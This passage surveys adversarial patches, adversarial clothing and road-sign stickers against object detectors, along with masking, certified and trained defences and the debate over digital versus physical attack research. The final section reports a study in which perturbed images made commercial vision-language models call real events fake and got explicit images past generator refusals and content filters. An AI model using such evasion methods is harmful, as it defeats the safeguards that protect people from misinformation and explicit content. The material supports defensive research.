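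Masking happens before the image reaches the detector. Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) finds areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply and reduces the contrast there. Jedi measures entropy, which is low for a blank wall and high for a busy pattern, and replaces high-entropy regions with content that fits the surroundings. Other defences use a second network trained on examples of patches. Segment and Complete (SAC) outlines the patch and removes it, while NAPGuard draws a box around it.

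An attacker can respond with a smoother or more natural-looking pattern. Trained defences also depend on which patches they were trained on. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, built patch detectors on two image networks. The older one, VGG16, worked best on patches that had appeared in training, but a vision transformer worked best on new patches, so accuracy on familiar patches is a poor guide to which detector to choose.

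Feature Norm Clipping (FNC) reduces a patch's influence inside the network. A convolutional network represents each part of an image as a list of numbers called a feature vector, and adversarial patches tend to produce vectors with unusually large norms, or lengths. FNC scales down any vector whose norm exceeds a set limit. For example, if ordinary regions produce norms of at most 20 and a patch produces a norm of 100, a limit of 20 shrinks the patch's vector to a fifth of its length without changing its direction. The patch is then less able to outweigh the evidence that a person is present.

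Adversarial training can use patches as well as faint perturbations, as in Wu and colleagues' training on rectangles. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) developed a simpler version for finding cars in aerial pictures, where labelled images are scarce; they had 780 for training. They put patches of random pixels on the cars instead of searching for the most damaging pattern, and for part of the training they also blacked out everything outside the cars' bounding boxes.

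They then attacked the detector with digital patches adapted to it. Its average confidence that a car was present was 0.62, compared with 0.14 to 0.30 for the other defences they tested. Random patches alone had raised average confidence only from 0.14 to 0.25, so most of the gain came from removing the backgrounds. A stronger adapted attack lowered the detector's average confidence to 0.48, just under the usual detection threshold of 0.5. With printed patches on real car roofs, the average was 0.75, but those patches were designed for the undefended detector.

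A protective frame adds a helpful pattern to an image without removing the attacker's. The Universal Defensive Frame (UDF) puts the same border on every image. The border is optimised together with an attacking patch, much as adversarial training optimises a model against its attacker.

### Proving an answer with two rounds of masking

A defence that has to find the patch may miss it. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) avoids the search by masking every place where the patch could be, and it works with any image classifier.

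1. Place a mask on the image in each of 36 positions, spaced so that at least one mask covers the whole patch wherever it is. Classify all 36 masked images.
2. If the labels all agree, return that label.
3. Otherwise, take each masked image whose label differs from the most common one, and add a second mask in each of the 36 positions. If the label never changes, return it.
4. If no label passes this test, return the most common label from the first round.

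The proof applies to any image that the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks. Suppose a picture of a dog meets this condition, and an attacker adds a patch that makes the classifier label it "cat". One of the 36 masks hides the patch completely. With that mask on, the attacked picture is identical to the original with the same mask, so the classifier labels it "dog", and the 36 labels cannot all be "cat".

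"Cat" cannot pass the second round either. If the first mask leaves part of the patch visible, one of the second masks will hide the patch and change the label to "dog". Nor can the method return "cat" in step 4 as the most common label. The image whose first mask hides the patch would have the less common label "dog" and keep it under every second mask, so the method would already have returned "dog" in step 3. The attacker therefore cannot make the method return "cat", even with full knowledge of the defence.

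Agreement proves the answer only because at least one masked image contains none of the attacker's pixels, which requires a limit on the size of the patch. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. For a 32-pixel patch in a 224-pixel image, with six mask positions in each direction, the masks start 33 pixels apart and are 64 pixels wide. None of these masks could fully cover a patch 70 pixels wide, so the attacker could influence all the labels and their agreement would no longer prove the answer.

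The defender can assume a larger patch, but the masks must then be larger too. For a patch 112 pixels wide, the masks are 130 pixels wide, and two of them can hide almost two thirds of the image. The table shows how the assumed patch size affects certified accuracy on ImageNet for a square patch anywhere in the image.

| Largest patch, share of image | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1% | 66.4% |
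| 2% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 59.0% |
| 8% | 46.1% |
| 25% | 20.5% |

Clean accuracy stayed above 80% in all these tests, compared with 84.8% for the undefended network. Each image took about 0.7 seconds.

The shape and number of patches matter too. On a sample of 500 images, certified accuracy was 63.2% for one patch covering 2% of the image but 45.8% for two patches of 1% each. Sharif and colleagues' glasses cover about 6.5% of a face image, but a rectangular mask has to be larger than that to hide them. A mask that hid a shirt and trousers would cover most of the person. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to pictures with several labels, where larger patches also need larger masks.

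Some certificates guarantee only that the system will detect an attack, which is easier to prove. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports 70.1% certified accuracy with a vision transformer for patches covering 2% of an ImageNet picture, up from 64.9% for earlier methods. But an attacker can trigger warnings on purpose, and Xiang and colleagues point out that a fully driverless car has nobody to take over when the model gives no prediction.

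### Certifying an image that may already carry a patch

PatchCleanser's certificate applies to a clean test image with a known label. In use, a system receives unlabelled images, some of which may already carry a patch. A defender could run the two-mask check and compare the results with the label the classifier predicts for the unmasked image. But if a patch has changed that label, the mask that hides the patch restores the original label, and the check fails. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proved that such a check can never certify a patched version of a certified image if the patch has fooled the underlying classifier.

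Their method treats clean and patched images differently. It first checks whether applying any pair of masks changes the label predicted for the unmasked image. If no pair does, it treats the image as clean, and certifies the label if no set of three masks changes it either.

If some pair of masks changes the label, MRCert looks for one mask after which no two further masks change it. That mask probably hides a patch. MRCert returns the label under that mask, and certifies it if no three further masks change it either. The extra masks are necessary because the certificate has to hold for every image within one patch of the input, including images with a second patch. These images also include the clean original, which differs from the input only inside the patch. A certified label is therefore the one the system would have given the original, though that label may be wrong.

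Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet pictures with patches 16 pixels wide, covering about 0.5% of the image. MRCert returned a correct and certified label for 35.1% of the patched pictures that fooled the underlying classifier, and for 24.8% when the patches were 32 pixels wide. The earlier masking method *PatchCURE* (2023) certified none at either size.

MRCert is less effective on clean images, where its certified accuracy with the 32-pixel limit was 39.5%, compared with 53.4% for PatchCURE. Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds each. MRCert makes certificates more useful after deployment, but it doesn't bring them closer to covering clothes, because the guarantee still assumes that an input has at most one patch and that the patch is within the size limit.

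### Printed patches in the 2025 benchmark

Uncertified defences have had encouraging results against printed patches. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defences, two of them certified, using 94 kinds of patch and 11 detectors. On digital images, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard each raised the average precision for detecting people from 30.7% with no defence to about 76%. NutNet uses a generative model to find regions that differ from ordinary image content, while PAD uses statistical differences between regions and a large segmentation model. NutNet was the most consistent of the three, with a lowest score of 55.8%, compared with 41.0% for PAD.

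The team then photographed 30 kinds of printed patch with a phone, producing 540 frames at three distances, five light levels and various angles. Defences that had done well on digital images generally did well on these photographs too. The exception was PAD, which found the patches but often mistook people for patches and hid them as well, and many other defences overtook it. It also needed about 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for a surveillance camera.

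Natural-looking patches were harder to stop. NAPGuard raised average precision by 42.6 points against one conventional attack but by only 7.8 points against a natural-looking one. The natural-looking patches also did less harm, leaving a score of 73.5% without any defence, so the defences had less to recover. Retraining three defences on the benchmark's wider range of patches raised their scores by about 15 points on average. Against one attack absent from the new training data, SAC's score rose from 4.2% to 71.3%, but Adyolo's rose only from 18.3% to 22.4%.

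In separate digital tests, Zheng and colleagues adapted the attacks to each defence. The adapted attacks easily bypassed SAC, while PAD and DIFFender, which uses a diffusion model, held up better. The researchers attribute this to complex or random components that make useful gradients hard to obtain. This is a weak reason for confidence, because earlier defences with the same properties failed once someone designed a better attack. The benchmark does not cover patterns printed on clothes and cars, which the researchers leave to future work.

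### Clothes adapted to the defence

Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested nine defences against adversarial clothes, starting with digital images of clothed figures and two detectors, Faster R-CNN and FCOS. No defence kept average precision above 6.0% on Faster R-CNN or 6.7% on FCOS. Random patterns did little damage to most of the defended detectors, so busy clothing alone doesn't explain the failures. The team adapted the patterns to only two of the defences, FNC and adversarial training with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255. The other seven failed against patterns designed for the undefended detector.

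For the physical test, the team printed the patterns on cloth and had them made into shirts and trousers. Two people wore the clothes and turned in circles in front of a camera. An attack succeeded in a frame if Faster R-CNN drew no box with confidence above 0.5 that sufficiently overlapped the person. The table gives the percentage of frames in which the attack succeeded. The last column is for a single set of clothes designed against the undefended detector, the ℓ∞-trained one and FNC together.

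| Defence | Clothes for undefended detector | Clothes for ℓ∞-trained detector | Clothes for FNC | Combined set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09 | 67.97 | 78.12 | 96.09 |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 5.47 | 76.56 | 7.81 | 64.84 |
| FNC | 95.31 | 46.88 | 99.22 | 98.44 |
| LGS | 28.12 | 78.91 | 13.28 | 82.81 |
| IDBD | 25.00 | 50.78 | 56.25 | 69.53 |
| SAC | 96.09 | 67.97 | 78.12 | 96.09 |
| APE | 92.19 | 65.62 | 75.00 | 94.53 |
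| UDF | 72.66 | 71.09 | 33.59 | 81.25 |
| Jedi | 78.91 | 83.59 | 96.88 | 87.50 |
| NAPGuard | 96.09 | 67.97 | 78.12 | 96.09 |

IDBD masks regions using both entropy and sharp pixel changes, and APE clips features only in regions that look suspicious.

When people wore clothes designed for the undefended detector, the ℓ∞-trained detector missed them in only 5.47% of frames. The miss rate rose to 76.56% when the clothes were designed for the ℓ∞-trained detector itself, so the training offered very little protection against an attacker who prepared for it.

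The combined set fooled every defence in at least 64.84% of frames, although the designers had targeted only two of the nine. Keeping a defence secret may therefore help less than the lower figures in the table suggest. SAC and NAPGuard have results identical to the undefended detector's in all four columns, so these patch finders apparently made no difference. They were trained to find separate patches and may not recognise a pattern that covers a whole garment.

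All the percentages are multiples of 1/128, which suggests that the team used 64 frames of each of the two wearers. If so, the ℓ∞-trained detector missed the person in 7 of 128 frames in one case and 98 of 128 in the other. That gap is far too large to be noise, but two people and one detector are too few to predict exact rates elsewhere.

From the front, the combined set succeeded in more than 80% of frames against every defence. Most defences did better from the side, where the camera sees less of the pattern. Attack success rates generally fell with distance, but averaged over all angles they stayed above 20% against every defence at every distance tested.

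### Spectral decomposition

A later defence, from Zhang, Chang and colleagues' *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026), combines masking with ℓ∞ adversarial training. It looks for unusually strong contrast at several scales. The method divides a greyscale copy of the image into two-by-two-pixel blocks and computes the brightness differences within each. It then shrinks the image by half and repeats the calculation, so later rounds pick up broader patterns.

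For example, if the left half of a block has a brightness of 0.2 and the right half 0.8, the difference is 0.6. The method blurs regions where the average difference over neighbouring blocks exceeds a threshold, which is 0.17 in the first round. It produces several versions of the image, each with a different number of rounds, then runs the detector on each version and merges the results. This takes 57 milliseconds per image, compared with 23 for the detector alone.

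An attacker could avoid the blurring with a low-contrast pattern, so the method passes the image to an ℓ∞-trained detector, which should resist small pixel changes. The team supports this combination with a proof that small pixel changes produce only small brightness differences. But the argument depends on the converse, that a pattern with small brightness differences must be a small change, which is false. For example, turning a boldly patterned shirt plain grey removes its contrast but can change most of its pixels by a large amount. The evidence for the combination is therefore experimental.

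Those experiments are encouraging. The table gives Faster R-CNN's average precision for people, in per cent, under digital attacks adapted to each defence.

| Attack | ℓ∞ training alone | Spectral masking alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat patch | 55.5 | 58.8 | 88.0 |
| Patch on a T-shirt | 9.6 | 60.2 | 62.0 |
| Repeating texture | 29.1 | 15.9 | 70.1 |
| Camouflage texture | 39.6 | 4.7 | 54.6 |

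The combination averages 68.7% over these attacks, about 22 points more than the best earlier defence with ℓ∞ training. On images without an attack it scores 96.1%. The improvement on textures stands out because neither part does well on its own. But results vary between detectors. On FCOS the combination scored only 31.8% against the camouflage texture, and on YOLOv8 it scored 53.1% against the same texture, compared with 60.4% for the older LGS defence with ℓ∞ training.

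Zhang and colleagues also report 100% average precision in physical tests against two kinds of real clothes. But these tests used existing recordings of clothes designed for the undefended Faster R-CNN. ℓ∞ training alone scored 99.0% and 100% on the same recordings, so the spectral part could add at most one percentage point. This agrees with the earlier clothes study, where the ℓ∞-trained detector also coped well with clothes designed for an undefended one. The team did not print clothes adapted to the combined defence. The combined defence's digital scores of 54.6% and 70.1% suggest that such clothes would work less often than against ℓ∞ training alone, but still fairly often.

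### Why the results differ

The size of the pattern explains part of the contrast between printed patches and clothes. In the standard test, the side of a patch is a fifth of the diagonal of the box around the person. At this size, Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 37.3% without a defence and more than 53% with FNC, even when the attacker knew about FNC and adapted the patch to it. When Zhang and colleagues made the sides one and a half times as long, FNC's advantage disappeared against adapted patches, but average precision with FNC stayed above 60% against unadapted ones.

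In the benchmark, larger patches were easier for defences to locate but harder to defend against. Hiding a large patch can also hide much of the person, leaving the detector little to recognise. The same problem limits masking certificates.

Whether an attack is adapted to the defence matters at least as much as size. The good physical results for ARMOR and spectral decomposition come from patterns designed for undefended detectors, and the benchmark ran its adapted attacks separately from its printed tests. These results are fairly good evidence of how a defence will perform against an attacker who reuses an existing design, but they provide little evidence about an attacker who has a copy of the defended model or designs a pattern against several likely defences at once.

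Realistic testing can change the ranking of defences as well as the strength of the attack. In the digital version of the combined-set test, Jedi had the highest average precision of the nine defences, at 17.2%, but it came fifth against the real clothes. The team attributes Jedi's digital score to unrealistic computer-generated images. PAD also did worse on photographs than expected from its digital results.

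Camera noise may be another neglected factor. Kumar and Agarwal found that a ResNet-50 classified 60.9% of patched images correctly, but only 19.7% when they also added random noise. Their comparison doesn't include noise alone, so it's unclear how much of the drop comes from the combination. *AdvScene* (2026) describes the evaluation of physical attacks as still limited, and *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) calls for tests with patches in places where an attacker could put them.

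The choice of measure can also make a defence seem better than it is. Average precision depends on whether a detector ranks real objects above false alarms, which it can do even if it gives every object a low confidence score. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, an ordinary fine-tuned detector had an average precision of 95% under an adapted attack, but its average confidence for the cars was only 0.14. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it would have missed most of them.

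## Why research sets physical attacks aside, and whether the reasons hold

Papers on digital attacks often exclude physical ones in a single sentence. Winter and colleagues restrict their 2026 benchmark for object detectors to "digital, non-patch-based attacks". They say that direct edits to the input image are by far the most common attack in the literature, and that physical attacks are usually an extension of digital ones. In *Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images*, Purnekar, Tondi and colleagues also say that most research targets digital attacks. Yet to show why detectors matter, Winter's team cites uses such as self-driving cars and video surveillance, where an attacker would usually find it easier to change the scene than the data.

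NIST's 2025 taxonomy classes both digital and physical attacks as evasion attacks, which cause errors in a model that is already trained. It groups attacks by what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and by the stage at which the attack happens. It lists physically realizable attacks as one type of white-box evasion, alongside attacks that optimise a perturbation for one input and universal attacks that work on many. These types overlap, since a pair of adversarial glasses is both optimised and physical.

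### Precision

One argument for the separation is that nobody can check a claim of robustness unless it specifies which changes the model withstands. A norm and a value of ε specify these changes in one line, so different teams can test the same claim and rank their models. No formula covers every sticker, shirt or beam of light that might pass unnoticed in a street. On this argument, researchers should work on the changes they can define.

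But a perturbation set can be exact without being a norm ball, the set of all changes up to a given size. The masking certificates for patches use this one:

S = { δ : δ is zero outside some square that covers at most 2% of the image }

Inside the square, the attacker can set the pixels to any values. This definition is as precise as an ℓ∞ limit but allows far larger changes. An attack that averages over many views is also well defined once researchers specify the range of views.

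These choices are arbitrary. One team might allow squares and another rectangles, or one might include night-time views and another leave them out, and neither would be wrong. A defender of norm balls could object to this, but 8/255 is also a convention, and digital research is less uniform than the objection implies. Winter and colleagues found that most attacks on detectors use norms but apply their limits in different ways, so they used two separate measures to compare how visible the attacks' changes were. The need for precision is a good reason to state the allowed changes exactly, but not a reason to favour small changes over large ones.

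### Cost, and what simulation can replace

Real-world trials are slow and hard to compare. One team photographs a patch at noon with a good camera, another at dusk with a phone, and their printers may differ too. A digital test runs on thousands of images, and anyone can repeat it.

Testing on people adds to the difficulty. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) reviewed how researchers test physical attacks and warned that poor testing can harm people outside the study, especially in vulnerable minority groups. According to VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020), clothing tests rarely varied the wearer's height or weight, and the review recommended including people with different body shapes or mobility aids. Following that advice would make trials more informative but also more expensive.

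Simulation can replace part of this work. In 2023, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues built the *REAP* benchmark from 14,651 road signs in 8,433 real street photographs. For each sign, they worked out how a flat patch would look stuck to it.

1. Find the outline of the sign and fit a polygon or an ellipse to it.
2. Use the corners, or the ends of the ellipse's axes, to calculate how the sign is turned towards the camera, and distort the patch to match.
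3. Compare the sign's brightness and contrast with those of a standard picture of the same sign. This gives two numbers, α and β, and each patch value P becomes αP + β.

Every step applied to the patch is differentiable, so an attacker can optimise the patch through the simulation, and a defender can train on the results. To check the realism, the team photographed 44 pairs of real signs with and without a printed patch. The simulated colours typically differed from the photographed ones by 0.11, or about 28 steps out of 255 if the scale runs from 0 to 1. That error is tolerable for a bold patch, but it is more than three times the usual limit for faint perturbations, so the simulation is too inaccurate to test a faint printed pattern.

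The attacker in the main tests knew everything about the detector and made one patch for each type of sign, using five example images. The table gives the percentage of signs that each detector missed or mislabelled. The last three columns are for detectors adversarially trained on patches. On a 36-inch stop sign, the smallest patch would cover about 9% of the surface and the largest pair about 37%.

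| Patch (inches) | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO | Faster R-CNN, trained | YOLOF, trained | DINO, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 18.5 | 14.1 | 3.1 | 21.0 | 9.4 |
| 10 × 10 | 15.4 | 33.7 | 32.0 | 3.8 | 22.5 | 1.8 |
| 10 × 20 | 22.4 | 42.7 | 35.4 | 6.1 | 27.1 | 1.2 |
| Two of 10 × 20 | 50.0 | 72.8 | 62.8 | 13.9 | 57.7 | 3.6 |

The smallest patch raised the error rate of the undefended detectors by only 11 to 18 percentage points. Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches are less dangerous than people had believed and that adversarial training may be enough to stop them. The first conclusion holds for small patches, but the largest pair of patches, close in size to the stickers in earlier stop-sign attacks, still caused errors on at least half the signs.

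The second conclusion is less well supported. The trained YOLOF failed on 57.7% of signs with the largest patches, and the trained DINO did better with patches than without them, which the team attributes to overfitting to the patches. The team also made a separate patch for each sign and describes the success rate of this attack as an upper bound for every threat model, but a better attack could exceed the rate that this one achieved.

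The benchmark also shows that a cruder simulation can overstate an attack's success. On a simpler version with 11 groups of signs, the team compared their method with the common practice of pasting one computer-drawn sign onto random backgrounds. The smallest patch succeeded against the undefended YOLOF on 88.6% of the drawn signs but only 38.9% of the real ones, and against the trained YOLOF on 73.4% and 12.7%. The ratio varied too much between types of sign for any fixed factor to correct the cruder results. Lighting affected the results more than angle did. Without the brightness adjustment, the attack's success rate was 23 percentage points higher on YOLOF and 14 points higher on Faster R-CNN.

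REAP leaves out anything that a single photograph with uniform brightness can't represent, such as a shadow across half the sign, glare, or the sequence of frames a moving car records. Checking its rendering also required real photographs. The cost of real trials is therefore a sound reason to run most tests in simulation and keep real trials for validation, but a weak reason to leave out physical attacks altogether.

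### Whether the digital problem contains the physical one

Every physical attack reaches the model as changed pixel values. Let x be the photograph the camera would have taken of the unaltered object and x′ the one it takes of the altered object. With δ = x′ − x, the model receives x + δ, as if a digital attacker had added δ to the file. A model that resists all digital attacks would therefore resist all physical ones.

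The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on which values of δ the digital defence covers. If S is the set of changes the model withstands and P is the set a physical attacker can cause, robustness on S implies robustness on P only if P lies entirely inside S.

If S contains every possible change, this condition holds, but no useful classifier can be robust when the attacker may replace the whole picture. Robustness is possible if S is an ℓ∞ ball with a budget of 8/255, but S then doesn't contain P, because a sticker can change a pixel by many times that amount.

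Another difficulty is that x is hypothetical, because the camera never records the same street twice with identical light and position. The measured size of δ therefore depends partly on which photograph of the unaltered sign someone chooses as the original. Digital attacks don't have this problem because they start from a particular file.

The argument works better when it compares digital and physical versions of the same attack. In discussing attacks on military AI, RAND, the US research organisation, describes digital delivery with full knowledge of the model as the attacker's best case. An attacker who can set each pixel of a sticker exactly should do at least as well as one who has to print it, so a defence that withstands the digital version should usually withstand the printed one. This supports testing defences with simulated stickers and clothes, but not testing them with faint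 perturbations instead. There are exceptions, such as the patch defence PAD, which did worse on photographs than its digital results suggested.

### Small changes as a first step

Some researchers accept that work on small perturbations doesn't cover stickers, but think the field should solve small perturbations first because they are easier, then apply what it learns to the harder problem. They argue that a model that changes its answer when pixel values move by 3% can't be trusted when they move by 50%.

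The premise that digital attacks are the easier test is less obvious than it sounds, because a digital attacker controls every pixel, while a sticker changes only part of the image. Hingun and colleagues cite success rates above 90% for imperceptible digital perturbations shared by all images of a class, and they found that a 10-inch patch caused far fewer errors. So a model can fail against digital attacks and still be fairly robust to a small sticker.

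Passing the test for faint perturbations also doesn't ensure that a model will withstand stickers or clothes. Digital adversarial training made one person detector more vulnerable to patches and gave poor protection against simulated glasses. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by almost 30 points between 2017 and 2024, yet in 2025 clothes designed for an ℓ∞-trained detector still hid their wearers from it in most frames. Because the models and tasks differ, this comparison can't measure how much of the progress carried over. A direct test would attack a series of networks of increasing digital robustness, with clothes or stickers newly adapted to each.

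Methods such as min-max training, averaging over transformations and adaptive attacks have carried over to physical attacks much better than digital robustness has. In this sense digital research was a useful first step. But these methods are already available, so there's no reason to wait until digital robustness is solved before working on physical attacks.

### The dispute over reliability

The oldest objection to studying physical attacks is that they don't work well enough to matter. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues pointed out that a moving car's camera records a sign from many distances and angles. They photographed printed adversarial images from varied distances and angles, and a neural network classified most of the photographs correctly. They argued that a car would misclassify such a sign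 only from a small range of distances.

They wrote that the danger would be real if someone could make an example that worked from most viewpoints. Otherwise, adversarial examples might turn out to be a curiosity with little practical effect. Athalye and colleagues made such an example the same year, a 3D-printed turtle.

Lu and colleagues then raised a narrower objection in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Eykholt and colleagues' stickers had fooled a classifier looking at cropped signs, but they didn't fool two common detectors that had to find the sign in the whole scene. Eykholt's team answered in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) with patterns optimised to fool a detector, YOLOv2. Indoors, YOLOv2 missed the altered signs in over 85% of video frames. Outdoors, it missed signs covered by a full poster in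 72.5% of frames and signs with stickers in 63.5%.

Both times, the sceptics judged the existing attacks correctly but wrongly expected the difficulty to last. Digital defences have a similar history.

Commercial products are a harder test because the attacker usually doesn't have the model. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2025) tested published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of cars on sale. Some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function of a particular system, but most did not carry over to others, and the overall success rate was much lower than academic results had suggested.

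They identified a likely cause. Many commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed the sign's position, so an attacker who wants to hide a stop sign must prevent detection in every frame. Suppose a sticker hides the sign in 90% of frames and the car records 20 frames on its approach. If the frames were independent, the sticker would hide the sign in all 20 only about 12% of the time. Real frames are not independent, because the angle and light change gradually, but a high success rate per frame can still become a low one per approach.

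Memory has the opposite effect when the attacker wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. On the same assumption, a fake that works in only 10% of frames would be detected as a real sign at least once in 88% of approaches. A system that accepts a single detection and remembers it is therefore better protected against hidden signs than against fake ones.

Another attack did work reliably on commercial products. Schneier's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* describes tests in which researchers inserted a few altered frames into a video. An image shown for 0.42 seconds reliably tricked a Tesla, and one shown for an eighth of a second fooled a Mobileye device. The systems treated a flat picture as a real object, and the researchers didn't have to find an unusual pattern, so the tests are weaker evidence about adversarial examples than about the rest of the system.

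#### A wrapped car in August 2026

The noRecognition project tries to hide people and vehicles from surveillance software. Its founder, the security specialist Bill Swearingen, built a system that generates a pattern, tests it against detection software, and adjusts the pattern if the software still finds the object. TechSpot reports that the system ran about 31 million tests and produced patterns that defeated all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried.

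Swearingen then worked with the car channel Donut Media to wrap a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and drive it past a Flock camera, a common licence-plate reader in the United States. According to Bitdefender, the camera recorded the car but its software logged nothing, although the wheels were a challenge. Swearingen presented the project at the Def Con security conference that month and said it had been effective.

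The demonstration is evidence that a pattern developed largely on open-source software can work against a commercial camera, but it provides little evidence of how often. TechSpot's account describes one car and one camera, and does not give the number of passes or mention a comparison drive in a plain wrap. Carscoops (2026) later reported that the wrap had to extend over the windows, so some of the effect may have come from covering the features that make a car recognisable. Swearingen is keeping his strongest patterns private to prevent camera companies from adapting, which also prevents other researchers from testing them. Paganini (2026), in *Project noRecognition*, describes the results as promising but sees significant gaps between simulation and real-world use.

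Relying on digital results is also a problem in live face recognition. In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) tested physical disguises in real life and concluded that digital perturbations work well but don't capture the complexity of a live system.

An unreliable attack can still do harm if it gets enough attempts. If 10,000 cars a day pass an altered sign, an attack with a 1% success rate would affect about 100 of them. A person trying to cross a city unrecognised needs a very high success rate, because a single camera may be enough to identify them. Low reliability is therefore a good reason not to trust adversarial clothing for privacy, but a much weaker reason to ignore stickers on signs.

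### Responsibility for the whole system

Another argument for setting physical attacks aside is that, although they can fool a model, the system around the model should stop them. A car has a map and often several sensors, it tracks objects over time, and a person may be able to intervene. On this view, if one sticker causes a crash, the designers have relied too much on one component, so physical attacks are a problem for system engineers rather than machine-learning researchers.

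The commercial systems' memory for signs supports this view, since it weakened hiding attacks without making the model itself more robust. The phantom images also support it. Training on faint perturbations would not help against them, because they really do look like signs, but a check that measured depth could reject a road sign with no physical object behind it.

However, redundancy helps only to the extent that the parts fail independently. An attack that fools each of two sensors in 10% of attempts will fool both in 1% if the failures are independent, but in up to 10% if the same conditions cause both failures. The University of Florida team found that one kind of repeating pattern affected several sensors and algorithms, so independence is a risky assumption.

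Human checks have a similar gap. Surveillance software processes far more video than people could watch, so operators mostly look at what it flags. If a patterned shirt makes the detector miss the person wearing it, operators get no alert to check. A reviewer could examine a random sample of footage, but would probably find the person long after the event.

The argument would also excuse researchers from studying digital attacks. A website can limit uploads, ask people to review suspicious pictures and compare the results of several models, but researchers still measure how often its classifier fails. Engineers who build a car or surveillance network need the same measurements for physical attacks to know how much protection the other parts must provide. These engineers can be responsible for the final system while model researchers supply the measurements.

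### Do attackers need imperceptible changes?

One argument against the usual priorities is that real attackers rarely need to make imperceptible changes to a given image. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for security problems that impose both constraints and found hardly any convincing ones. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over. A spammer can choose the picture to send and edit it visibly, as long as customers can still read the message.

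Gilmer and colleagues proposed classifying attackers by what they must preserve. Some need an input that nobody can distinguish from the original. Others need only keep the content, as a spammer does, and others need only avoid looking suspicious, as with a pair of patterned glasses. The least restricted can submit anything at all. A norm ball roughly describes the first group, which Gilmer and colleagues considered the least common in practice. They argued that much of the field was studying this rare attacker and neglecting more realistic cases, including physical attacks.

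*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, May 2026) concedes that visible stickers and unusual inputs often achieve the same ends. But it identifies a setting that has become common since 2018, where people ask vision-language models (which answer written questions about images) to check photographs on social media, compare products or judge whether a picture is acceptable. The attacker only has to upload a file, and an obvious alteration might make the person reading the answer distrust it.

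The attack is an ordinary PGD search. A group of public CLIP models converts images and text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that are similar when the meanings are similar. The attacker changes a photograph until its embedding resembles that of a chosen target:

maximise Σ sim(f(x), f(target)) over x, subject to ‖x − original‖∞ ≤ ε

The sum runs over the public models, f, and "sim" is cosine similarity. The team then gave the altered picture to commercial models whose weights they had never seen. Most tests used ε = 8/255, the same perturbation limit as the CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

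In one test, researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 landing, to match the phrase "fake news", and asked six models five times whether each event was real. Gemini 3 Pro labelled the events fake in every trial, Grok 4.2 in 97.5%, GPT 5.4 in 67.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 37.5%. Eight photographs are a small sample, but the attack transfers to models from several companies.

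In another, they altered photographs of ten celebrities to resemble one another. Four models failed to identify the right person in 84% to 96% of cases, but matched the photograph to the attacker's chosen person in only 22% to 54%. As with the adversarial glasses, hiding an identity was easier than impersonating someone.

The clearest before-and-after comparison of an attack used ten explicit photographs. Three image generators refused every request to make cartoon versions of the originals. After the team altered the photographs to resemble dolls or teddy bears, the generators accepted 70% to 100% of the requests, depending on the model and the target. Two commercial filters that had flagged the originals classified the altered photographs as neutral.

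Gilmer and colleagues' objection still applies to evading filters, since someone trying to get an explicit picture past one may not mind a visible border or a change of colour if the content survives. The fact-checking case is harder for them to dismiss because the reader has to see an ordinary photograph while the model identifies it as something else. But pictures with prominent text were harder to alter, probably because the models recognise the words, and for some of these the team raised the budget to 32/255, which makes the alteration easier to notice.

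These attacks used a technique that had been public for about a decade, so researchers can't justify separating digital from physical research by saying the digital problem is solved. They also don't need to claim that only digital attackers are serious. Tests with small perturbations reflect a realistic threat to a website that accepts uploads, while tests with stickers, clothes and light suit a camera better. A defender can choose between these tests by asking where the attacker could make a change and who would have to overlook it.
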